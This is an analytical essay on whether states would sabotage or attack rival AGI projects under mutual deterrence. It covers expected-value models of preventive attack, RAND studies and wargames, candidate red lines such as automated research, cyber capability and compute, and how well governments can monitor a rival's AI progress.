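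A government can often wait and learn more before deciding whether to attack, but the rule leaves out this option. Suppose the government will know for certain in a month whether the project will succeed, but by then an attack will have only a 30% chance of working. If it waits, it will attack only if the project is going to succeed, and each such attack is worth 0.3 × 100 − 15, or 15 points. Waiting is therefore worth 15*q* on average, while attacking now is worth 50*q* − 15. Attacking now is better only if *q* is above about 0.43.

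If the attack would still have a 50% chance of working in a month, the government should wait unless it is already certain. If the chance would fall to 15%, waiting has no value and the tipping point returns to 0.3. Strategists say a window is closing when a state can act now but soon won't be able to, and in this rule the window closes as *s* falls. A leader who expects a fast takeoff will see little point in waiting for better intelligence.

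Uncertainty can therefore push a government either way, as RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* also observes. It may discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they can't estimate. But a small chance of ruin can also account for most of the expected loss. A leader who thinks the loss would be 50 with 90% probability and 550 with 10% probability should treat *L* as 100, even though the most likely loss is 50.

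### Would an AI lead be decisive against a nuclear power?

In a chapter on AGI in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, or even coerce it on matters it considers vital. If he is right, many people greatly overestimate *L*.

Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear-armed state can destroy the cities without defeating the army first, so its safety depends much less on its size. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but nobody can safely invade it. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid the stronger side.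 An AI lead that produced a far richer economy and better drones would make its owner stronger, which matters more in a conventional war than in a nuclear crisis.

To escape this situation, the leader would need to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly all of them. Destroying them would mean finding submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles and hitting them all together, which would take thousands of uncertain steps that could not be realistically rehearsed. If, for example, the plan had a thousand independent steps that all had to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of success, the plan would have about a 37% chance of succeeding. Fearon doubts that AGI could even estimate such a probability reliably.

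He thinks defence looks even harder, because a threatened state can add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the other country in advance. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could control the minds of a country's generals. But he thinks that arguments which grant AGI unlimited power prove too much. If a machine could do anything, no country could trust even its own leaders with it, and the rational policy would be to destroy all such research everywhere, including at home, rather than try to win the race.

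His argument has a large effect on the rule's result. If a nuclear-armed state would lose only 30 points from a rival's lead, the tipping point becomes 15/(0.5 × 30), or 1. With any smaller loss, the state would not attack even if it were certain that its rival would succeed.

The argument has gaps. It assumes that the weaker state has arranged its nuclear forces well and has time to respond as the threat develops, which a very fast takeoff might not allow. Fearon accepts that a conventional attacker could gain a large short-run advantage if it alone could find its enemy's hidden cyber tools and disable its command systems. He also excludes from the argument territory that a nuclear power does not regard as vital. China might see a rival's AI lead as the end of its hopes for Taiwan, and could consider that a heavy loss even if nobody could invade China itself. The argument also gives no reassurance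 to countries without nuclear weapons.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, give a reason to doubt that *q* is high. They expect the major powers to reach each important stage of AI at nearly the same time, and a leader to be unsure how large its lead is or how long it will last. Such a leader would have little reason to attempt anything dramatic.

Mueller argues that stability depends less on how fast AGI is approaching and what it will do than on what decision-makers expect. He cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse to them. A government could attack because it was convinced that its rival would soon be capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible.

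### Evidence from studies and exercises

RAND has done much of the research on which beliefs would lead to an attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework from research on preventive war and applied it to three scenarios. They assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and examined its political consequences. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* is a later version of the study.

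The study's four variables, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, fit the rule closely. The nature of the expected shift in power corresponds to *q* and *L*, the effectiveness of the possible attacks to *s*, and their costs to *c*. The fourth variable, how inevitable leaders think a conflict with the rival is, also belongs in *L*, because a powerful rival is less of a threat if it will probably leave you alone. Leaders are most likely to attack if they expect explosive economic growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also think the change will be fast and the first state to reach AGI will stay ahead.

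Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a preventive attack is more likely when a state wants to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one. Under the rule, this could happen because a state that already has AGI knows what it can do, may be able to use it in the attack, and may fear retaliation less. If *s* is 0.8 and *c* is 10, the tipping point is 0.25 even when losing its monopoly would leave the state only 50 points worse off.

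This finding fits poorly with MAIM, which mainly aims to stop a project before it succeeds. If the study is right, the risk of attack is greater after one side has succeeded, and the target is the country that is catching up. But the finding comes from reasoning about scenarios, since no state has ever had AGI. The low overall estimate also has little independent support. An article that RAND summarised under the title *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* is similarly reassuring, but Burdette and Mueller are two of its four authors.

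*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND exercise in which participants advised the American president in a meeting led by a simulated National Security Advisor. In the first turn, they received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it called AGI, and asked the government for support.

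Predd and colleagues report that participants disagreed about what China would gain by getting there first. Their views on this affected how seriously they took options that might help American AI but endanger stability with China. Those who thought the advantage was real wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or counter China's. Participants who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether being first brings a lasting advantage.

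A game that includes several governments comes closer to testing whether a state would attack. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), players usually form four teams that represent governments and technology companies. The game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military action to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. They say this concern has grown over time. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a state losing the race would behave this way.

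Exercises like these are good for finding out which disagreements matter and what information officials would want. They can also produce options the designers had not thought of. But the frequency of attacks in a game is weak evidence of how likely they are in real life, because the players lose nothing in a war and the designers decide how dangerous the situation looks. Two Moonshots also provides evidence only about how people advising an American president might argue, and none about a Chinese leadership meeting.

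The Two Moonshots results also cannot show that belief in a first-mover advantage causes people to favour aggressive action. Participants came with their own beliefs, so someone who already favoured a tough policy might have exaggerated the advantage to justify it. A better test would randomly assign people to groups, tell some groups that AGI gives a lasting lead and others that it doesn't, and compare what they recommend.

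### What Washington and Beijing seem to believe

American government bodies and AI company leaders often publicly describe AGI as a prize for whoever gets there first. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI (cited in *Against racing to AGI*). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that democracies need to develop AGI before authoritarian states do.

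RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) reports a similar mood in national security circles, which see the competition with China as a sprint to a clear finish line that one country will cross in the next few years. It argues that they are wrong and recommends preparing for a marathon to spread AI through the economy. Jacob Stokes's list of possible responses to a Chinese lead suggests that at least some American experts take that prospect seriously.

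But talk of winning a race does not prove that officials expect a decisive advantage. They may be thinking of exports, jobs or ordinary military strength, and such talk is useful to anyone who wants a larger budget. Mueller points out that companies also have an interest in making AGI sound momentous, because it attracts investment. The arguments in *Two Moonshots* suggest that American opinion on the value of being first is far from settled. *Against racing to AGI* notes the change in rhetoric but denies that a race to AGI is already under way.

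There is less evidence about Beijing's views. According to Delaney, influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong and keep to this view, he adds, China may be working on different designs while the American approach succeeds. But he expects China to follow American AI closely and to have the spies and analysts to do it well, so its beliefs should not be too far from the facts.

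Mueller suggests that China's leaders might not want to stop an American project. They could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to better use. Sabotage would then damage work that China hoped to benefit from. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control and use a private company's AGI.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect more alarm. They write in AI Frontiers that many American security analysts already understand the strategic stakes, and that we should assume Chinese analysts are equally alert. That is an assumption, not evidence of what Chinese analysts think. Their argument about preparation is better. Intelligence agencies spy on rivals and cyber forces prepare attacks as part of their ordinary work, even when little is at stake, so a government can have an attack ready before its leaders believe in superintelligence.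 To use it, the leaders would still have to think the danger justified the consequences of an attack.

Under this rule, Chinese scepticism makes an attack less likely. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 20% chance that language models will lead to superintelligence, and a 70% chance that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive advantage. Then *q* is 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14, well below the tipping point. If Beijing raised the first figure to 60%, *q* would be 0.42 and an attack would be worthwhile. An impressive American result could change Chinese minds within weeks, but by then the project might be close to completion, leaving little time to attack.

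Until then, Chinese scepticism makes an attack less likely, but it also removes the threat that MAIM needs. If Beijing does not fear American language models, the prospect of Chinese sabotage gives the United States no reason to hold back. American officials who do believe AI could bring a decisive advantage might still be prepared to attack a Chinese project, in which case MAIM would deter only China.

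### Shared beliefs about danger

The danger discussed so far is that the rival succeeds and uses its power. *Against racing to AGI* bases its case for restraint largely on dangers that threaten the winner too. A hurried developer may lose control of its AI, or the race may bring on a nuclear crisis. The paper first sets out the situation as supporters of racing see it. The payoffs show only the order of preference, with the American payoff first in each cell.

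| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

The United States and China each get a higher payoff by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose racing is dangerous for everyone, so that each side loses 1.5 points if only one races and 2 points if both do.

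| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| **United States races** | 2.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |

As in the earlier restraint game, each side now does best by matching the other. Racing is still the better choice against a rival that races, because a state that holds back alone still faces most of the danger and also falls behind. *Against racing to AGI* also accepts that racing may make sense if the opponent is certain to race, but considers such certainty implausible.

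Restraint therefore depends on shared beliefs about danger. If only Washington accepts the danger, Beijing still believes the payoffs are those in the first table, so it races whatever Washington does. Washington expects this and races too, because racing gives it 0 and holding back gives it −1.5. Both governments also race if they both accept the danger but each thinks the other doesn't.

In a RAND model, states decide whether to accelerate AI development by weighing the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding shared risks such as misuse and loss of control to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation. These results depend on payoffs the modellers chose, so they can't show whether actual governments perceive enough danger to cooperate.

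If only one government believes that AI could escape human control, an attack may be more likely than if neither did. A government that fears losing control of its own AI will also fear that its rival will lose control of theirs. Suppose it sees a 20% chance that the rival's project will lead to domination and a separate 15% chance that the project will end in a loss of control, with a loss of 100 in either case. Neither probability alone reaches the 30% tipping point, but together they total 35%, so the government attacks.

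### The risk of convincing leaders

In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes the resulting dilemma as a trap for people who work on AI policy. He asks whether they should inform leaders thoroughly about how powerful AI may become or mostly avoid the subject. Informing leaders seems obviously right, but if the RAND study is correct, those convinced that AGI will be decisive are the most likely to attack.

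Mueller advises a country that leads in AI not to oversell the military potential of AGI while its rival feels insecure. He recognises that companies and individuals with reasons to promote AGI are much louder on the subject than the American government. Sarah Kreps, in the same volume, sees more danger in a long period when nobody knows what rivals can do, and thinks a faster, more open race might produce shared expectations. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed encourages developers to neglect safety, which would give governments a sound reason to be afraid.

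Keeping leaders uninformed is also risky. Leaders who know little about AI can't prepare for it, and may first learn about it during a crisis, from someone who wants them to act. Accurate information can also reduce the risk of attack. If the true probability of a decisive advantage is 10% and a president believes it is 40%, a good briefing makes an attack less likely. So does a briefing on Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons, or on how easily a developer could recover from sabotage. The dilemma over whether to inform leaders is most severe if the alarming view is correct and they have not yet accepted it.

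Supporters of MAIM need governments to fear a rival's superintelligence enough to attack a project that is close to it, but not so much that they attack other AI work too. Suppose ordinary AI research has a 5% chance of leading to a decisive advantage and an all-out bid has a 50% chance. If the tipping point is 30%, a state attacks the all-out bid but leaves ordinary research alone, so its rival can avoid attack by holding back. But if leaders come to believe the loss would be 1,000 rather than 100, the tipping point falls to 3%. The state then attacks ordinary research too, and holding back no longer protects the rival.

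## Can rivals agree on which AI capabilities cross the line?

A threat to attack only all-out bids for superintelligence leaves ordinary AI research safe only if both governments agree on which projects count as all-out bids. Even if Washington and Beijing could each see everything that happens in the other's data centres, they could still disagree about whether what they saw broke the rules.

Rivals with different fears would draw the line in different places. A government that worries most about losing control of AI will want to forbid systems that design their own successors, whoever owns them. One that worries about a rival's weapons may care more about capabilities in hacking or missile defence. Each will also prefer a line that lets it keep the capabilities it already has.

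### What makes a line hold

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Terminal, and nearly everyone chose noon. He called such an answer a focal point, which people converge on because each expects the others to find it obvious. Enemies use focal points too, as when armies in the Second World War mostly refrained from using poison gas against each other. Schelling pointed out that "no gas" is a much simpler rule than "some gas", which would need an understanding about how much, where and against whom. Rivers, borders and zero make good limits because they mark a change in kind, whereas either side could ask why a limit of 37% isn't 38%.

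Even an obvious limit can have gaps. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman, 2015) describes crises as contests in which one state looks for gains it can take without crossing the other's red line. Such a gain is a fait accompli, which the other side must either accept or answer by escalating. In the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, one of Altman's cases, each side found a way to act without firing on the other. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways to the western part of the city, and Western governments flew in supplies.

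Altman also collected data on every land grab since 1918 and found that two-thirds targeted a grey area, such as an ambiguous border or an island between two countries. This would be weaker evidence if most disputed territory were ambiguous anyway. But his explanation is plausible, because a state that loses land in a grey area will find it harder to insist that its rival crossed a line.

A state can also advance its project in steps that are each too small to justify a war. *Salami Tactics* (2021) warns that this approach, called salami slicing, can leave the defender, rather than the aggressor, to decide whether to escalate. Under the rule for preventive attack in the previous section, a government strikes once it thinks the rival's chance of success has passed some threshold, say 30%, however small the latest step was. But it would struggle to explain to its public, or to the rival, why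 it tolerated a 29% chance but not a 31% chance.

Publishing the line doesn't remove the problem. An NSI briefing on faits accomplis (2018) calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" and recommends tripwires in many cases, with West Berlin as the precedent. The Western garrison there could not have stopped a Soviet army, but an attack would have killed American soldiers and made it very hard for the United States to stay out. It is hard to think of an equivalent inside a Chinese AI company.

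A precise line can also look like permission for everything it leaves out. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the American government for treating uranium enrichment above 90% as the decisive sign of an Iranian bomb, because this suggested that Washington would tolerate work on warhead design. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, likewise thinks that a preference for tangible indicators has confused efforts to draw lines for nuclear programmes.

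Altman and Miller compare possible nuclear red lines by looking for weaknesses in each that a determined state could exploit. AI thresholds need the same scrutiny. A good threshold would be clear to both sides, come early enough for a government to act before the danger arrived, and exclude harmless AI.

### Automated AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the line at fully automated AI research. The rule "no research without people" has some of the simplicity of "no gas". It would also forbid very little, since chatbots, medical AI and even AI assistants for researchers would still be allowed.

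Announcements in 2026 by two leading American developers show how hard it would be to apply such a line. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. The same month, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of the pace.

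Neither company has crossed the line as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, because people are still in charge. But the measures could easily support different conclusions about how close the companies are. OpenAI's measure is the size of task a system can handle, Anthropic's 26% is the share of the work that the model leads, and the finding about pace concerns the effect on progress. Anthropic's share rose more than 26-fold in six months without a sustained doubling of pace. A Chinese official looking at the share might think a recursion was beginning, while an American official looking at the pace might see nothing unusual. Giving both officials full access to the companies' records would not settle which measure should define the line.

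A line drawn at full autonomy also leaves a gap just below it. Suppose AI does some share of the research almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the share is 26%, the whole job takes 74% as long, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. At 50% the pace doubles, and at 90% it rises tenfold. Real research doesn't divide this neatly, and people still spend time supervising work that a model leads. But Hendrycks and colleagues use a tenfold speed-up, which would squeeze a decade of AI progress into a year, to show why full automation is dangerous. On this arithmetic, a company could reach that speed with people still doing a tenth of the work, and truthfully say that it had never crossed the line.

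Abecassis makes a similar objection in his essay for MIRI. Each generation of models speeds up AI researchers a little more, so there may never be a day when anyone can say the line has just been crossed. He also thinks automated research is the latest point at which a line could be drawn. A system that writes ordinary software one week might soon afterwards be used to design a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

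How long a state can wait before disrupting a rival's project depends on how long a recursion takes. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt the process. Abecassis thinks the process could plausibly be too fast for anyone to identify and respond to. Even a few months could be tight if states follow MAIM's escalation ladder. If a government took three weeks to try each of four measures and see whether it worked, it would need twelve weeks, nearly all of a three-month recursion.

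In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define a country's breakout time as the time it needs to secretly advance beyond the permitted level of AI capability. They warn that once AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for a country with limited computing power. Governments might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so rivals may have little time to agree on a line before that stage.

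### Dangerous cyber capability

Barnett and Scher suggest that the line could also be drawn at training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill at cyberattacks. An appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* also lists highly sophisticated cyberattack among its critical capabilities, alongside expert-level virology and autonomous AI research. An advantage of using hacking is that testers can give a model a definite task, such as breaking into a copy of a power company's network, and see whether it succeeds.

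But the result depends on how they run the test. A model that fails on its own may succeed with better software tools, more attempts or a little extra training. Abecassis notes that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, and that a model's abilities can grow considerably after its main training. A company could therefore cross this line by accident and find out afterwards, in which case there may be no single decision for a rival to deter.

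A line drawn at cyber capabilities would also cover a lot of useful AI. Defenders look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers, and a model that is excellent at programming will probably be good at finding them. A model that crosses the line might give rivals some warning of automated AI research, which draws on many of the same skills. But if they fear a cyberattack, the line would give them no advance warning, because a model that crosses it would already be dangerous.

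This threshold is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, which relies partly on cyberattacks, because each government would be improving the capability it told its rival not to develop. Hendrycks and colleagues, arguing against a voluntary moratorium, also observe that militaries want such hazardous capabilities. A ban on particular uses, such as attacks on nuclear command systems, might be more workable, but it would restrain behaviour rather than AI development.

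### Computing power and chips

Abecassis prefers earlier lines, at chip production or concentrated computing power (compute). These lines involve physical things that officials can count, and a country would cross them well before the danger arises, because it has to make or buy chips before it can train a model on them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its performance on standard tests, so compute is a reasonable guide to capability.

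Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability at any one threshold. Suppose two governments forbid training runs above a certain size, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as effective every year. After two years, a run just below the limit could produce a model that would have taken almost nine times the limit when they signed. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each time they would have to argue again about where to set it. Barnett and Scher also point out that a dangerous ability might need only a small amount of extra training on an existing model, which would be much harder to notice or prevent than a huge new run.

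A limit on training would also miss the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, which is running thousands of copies of an already trained AI researcher. This takes a great deal of compute, but much of that compute is for running the model rather than training it. A limit on the total compute in one place would cover both training and running models, but it would also cover a large data centre used only to answer customers' questions.

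Chip production is the clearest and broadest of the four thresholds. Only a few companies can make the best chips, and their factories are hard to mistake for anything else. But the same chips also run medical software, scientific models and consumer chatbots. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, and says it aims to forestall advanced AI altogether rather than police its final stage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to enriched uranium, but they propose controls mainly to keep chips from terrorists and rogue states, and they want great powers to keep using AI to compete.

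Another weakness of the early lines is that the world has already crossed them. Companies already make advanced chips and gather them in enormous data centres. Enforcing these lines would therefore mean telling a rival to stop something it is already doing, which Schelling called compellence, rather than deterring it from starting. Compellence usually requires a deadline and a visible retreat. Altman found that states gain territory far more often by seizing it than by coercing another state into handing it over, which suggests that such demands rarely succeed. The two governments could avoid a retreat by freezing production or compute at present levels. But China would probably see a freeze as a way to make its disadvantage permanent, since American export limits already keep it from buying the best chips.

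Both sides could recognise an early line most easily, but it is also harder to back with a believable threat because it gives them less reason to fight. If a new chip factory adds only a few percentage points to a rival's chance of gaining a decisive advantage, a missile strike on it will look worse than doing nothing.

### Can a vague line deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. They agree that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" would not effectively shape anyone's expectations. But they say governments could start with a deliberately ambiguous line and use continuing talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments. If talks failed, governments could use a mild early attack to signal that the rival had gone too far.

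One of their examples is the American power grid. Generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the grid. This is weak evidence that the vague threat worked, because rivals may have had little to gain from an attack. Attacking a power grid is also a deliberate act, whereas AI companies approach the line in the ordinary course of business, every time they improve their products.

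Their other example is law, where people manage to follow standards such as "reasonable" care. But courts decide what was reasonable, and their past rulings guide everyone else. Two governments arguing about an AI project have no judge they both accept. Talks could build a similar body of understandings, case by case, if AI progressed slowly enough for them to keep up.

A vague red line can restrain a rival more than a precise one. Suppose each step China takes towards superintelligence is worth 1 point to it, and an American attack would end the project and subtract 30 points. If Washington says it will attack at the tenth step, and China believes it, China takes nine steps and stops. If China knows only that the line is at one of the next 20 steps, each equally likely, the first step carries a 5% chance of attack. The expected loss of 1.5 points outweighs the gain of 1, so China takes no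 steps at all.

But suppose the line could be at any of the next 100 steps. The first step now carries an expected loss of only 0.3 points, so China takes it and keeps going. Each safe step leaves fewer places where the line could be, which makes the next step riskier. China stops after 70 steps, when the next one carries a one-in-thirty chance of attack. By then there is a 70% chance that the United States has already attacked. An announced line at the fiftieth step would have stopped China after 49 steps without any attack. And if China had thought from the start that there was an even chance of no line at all, it would never stop on its own, because each safe step would make it more confident that Washington was bluffing.

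A vague line can still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but only if both sides have a fairly narrow idea of where it lies. Brewer and Miller, in *A Redline for Iran?*, quote the American envoy's warning that Washington would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort", which Tehran could have read in many ways. Altman and Powers (2022) point out in *When Redlines Fail* that stating a line exactly has its own risk, because an adversary can ignore it, but they still don't think governments should give up on red lines.

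Early escalation is a poor way to narrow the range. Suppose that in one month a Chinese company starts a record training run, lets AI lead half of its research and opens a new data centre. If American hackers then damage the cooling system, Beijing will know that Washington objects to something, but not which of the three it objects to. If the hackers hide their work well, Beijing may learn nothing. An attack with a clear explanation would work better, but it would give up the secrecy that makes low-level sabotage attractive.

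### Experiments on uncertain thresholds

Economists and psychologists have used games to test how groups behave when nobody knows exactly where a dangerous threshold lies. The games were meant to study climate change, but the players saw only money and a target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips for the group at €0.10 each and 10 more at €1 each, and every chip bought paid each member €0.05. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

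When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached that threshold, and most players bought exactly 15, an equal share. All ten groups succeeded when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, groups contributed an average of 77 chips. Only one of the ten groups bought enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and its chance was 7%. Players had proposed higher targets than when the threshold was known, but 82% of them contributed less than they had pledged.

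Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, ran the game with 500 students to find out how much uncertainty about the threshold would undermine cooperation. Withholding one of the expensive chips saves a player €0.95, the €1 price minus the €0.05 the chip would have returned. If the group would otherwise have just enough chips to be safe, withholding one also raises the risk of losing €15. When the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each missing chip adds ten percentage points of risk, an expected loss of €1.50, so players gain by contributing. When the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is only €0.75, and they do better to withhold. In theory, the dividing line is a range of 15.8 chips.

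| Threshold | Expected cost of withholding a chip | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Better information can help even when it arrives late. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play a ten-round version of the game in groups of six, with a threshold anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning clearly raised contributions, from an average of about $101 without a warning to $124.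 But just two of the ten groups that received it paid the $132 needed to guarantee their safety.

These games are more like the shared danger of losing control of AI than like MAIM. Nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before its makers can no longer control it, and each country gains from its own progress while a disaster would harm both. The experiments suggest that fear of reaching that point will not restrain rivals who know only roughly where it is, but that rivals could still cooperate if they disagreed somewhat about how bad the disaster would be. The results are a limited guide to governments, though, because the players were students who played once for a few euros, while governments can watch each other for years and respond to what they see.

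Under MAIM, by contrast, a rival decides whether to attack, and the attack hits the state that crossed the line. A country cannot rely on someone else's restraint to save its own data centres, so there is little of the temptation to leave the sacrifice to others that ruined cooperation in the experiments. Unlike nature, the rival can also explain its line. The range still matters, because a penalty restrains people much less when each further step adds only slightly to the risk of incurring it.

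Barrett and Dannenberg recommend replacing an uncertain natural penalty with one that governments design, such as the trade restrictions that helped the Montreal Protocol protect the ozone layer. A threat of sabotage could serve as that penalty for AI, but only if states can locate the line that triggers sabotage more easily than the point at which AI becomes dangerous. The line would be hard to draw at automated research, because developers' own measures already differ on how near automated research is. A limit on compute would be easier to locate, provided the two governments could agree on a number and keep revising it.

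## Can a state tell how far a rival's AI has advanced?

Suppose the United States and China have agreed that neither may fully automate its AI research. Each then has to find out early enough to act if the other has done so. The evidence is inside buildings owned by the other country's companies, on machines that look much the same whatever program they run.

### What outsiders can see

A government can learn a good deal about a rival's AI without spies. Frontier data centres use enormous amounts of power and give off heat that satellites can detect, and large purchases of advanced chips are hard to hide completely.

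It is much harder to see what the chips are being used for. Satellite photographs do not show a better training algorithm or a finished model that its developer has not released. A data centre where thousands of AI systems are designing their successor may look the same from outside as one used to answer customers' questions. Outsiders know about automated research mostly because companies publish figures on it. Beijing, for example, could hardly have inferred from Anthropic's electricity use that Claude was doing a growing share of the company's research.

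A state can count a rival's chips accurately and still misjudge how far its AI has advanced. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead, but released models suggest a lead of about seven months. The institute thinks Chinese developers recover about six and a half months through distillation, or training a model on the answers of a rival's model. An American analyst who only counted chips would therefore think China was about half a year further behind than it is.

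In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold gives four reasons to doubt that states can observe each other well enough for MAIM to work.

1. Computing power, chips and data centres are poor measures of progress on their own. New algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data may matter just as much.
2. Progress may come in sudden bursts, faster than agencies can collect and interpret evidence.
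3. Many companies do the work, some of them at several sites, so there is a great deal to watch.
4. Spying can itself cause a crisis, and a state that spies to monitor a project can also use what it learns to catch up.

Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China is trying to build superintelligence. Arnold also worries that the United States might miss a powerful new model design and respond too late.

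Arnold thinks China can track its rival's progress more easily, because American companies have weak security and work in an open society. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and have close ties to their government, but they publish many of their best models, which the United States can download and study. China still has a better chance of learning what American companies have not released.

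### Two surprises

Arnold's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a little-known Chinese company released in January 2025. DeepSeek used far less money and hardware than American developers spent on comparable models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. The publication inferred that American intelligence had given no proper warning.

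That inference may be wrong, since officials can overlook a warning or have reasons to deny receiving one. R1 was also far from automating AI research. But DeepSeek released the model openly, and a government that can be surprised by an open release will probably be worse at tracking a secret project.

American analysts watched Chinese AI much more closely after R1, but Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still surprised many of them in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that the model beat the leading American models in one set of coding tests. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

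Experts then disagreed about what the model showed. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (2026) cites a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3* (2026), put the model at least four months behind, and probably six. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found it significantly weaker than the best models at cyberattacks. Anyone could use Kimi K3, but an intelligence agency would have to judge a model it had never seen.

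### What a warning is worth

Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious-looking projects have crossed the line. Intelligence analysts flag 80% of those 50 projects and 10% of the 950 harmless ones, which produces 40 correct warnings and 95 false ones. A flagged project therefore has only about a 30% chance of having crossed the line.

If 10% of the projects have crossed the line, the same analysts produce 80 correct warnings and 90 false ones, so a warning has a 47% chance of being correct.

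The table is based on the earlier rule for preventive attack, in which a government strikes if it thinks the chance of a rival gaining a decisive advantage is above 30%, and on the assumption that every crossing is certain to bring such an advantage.

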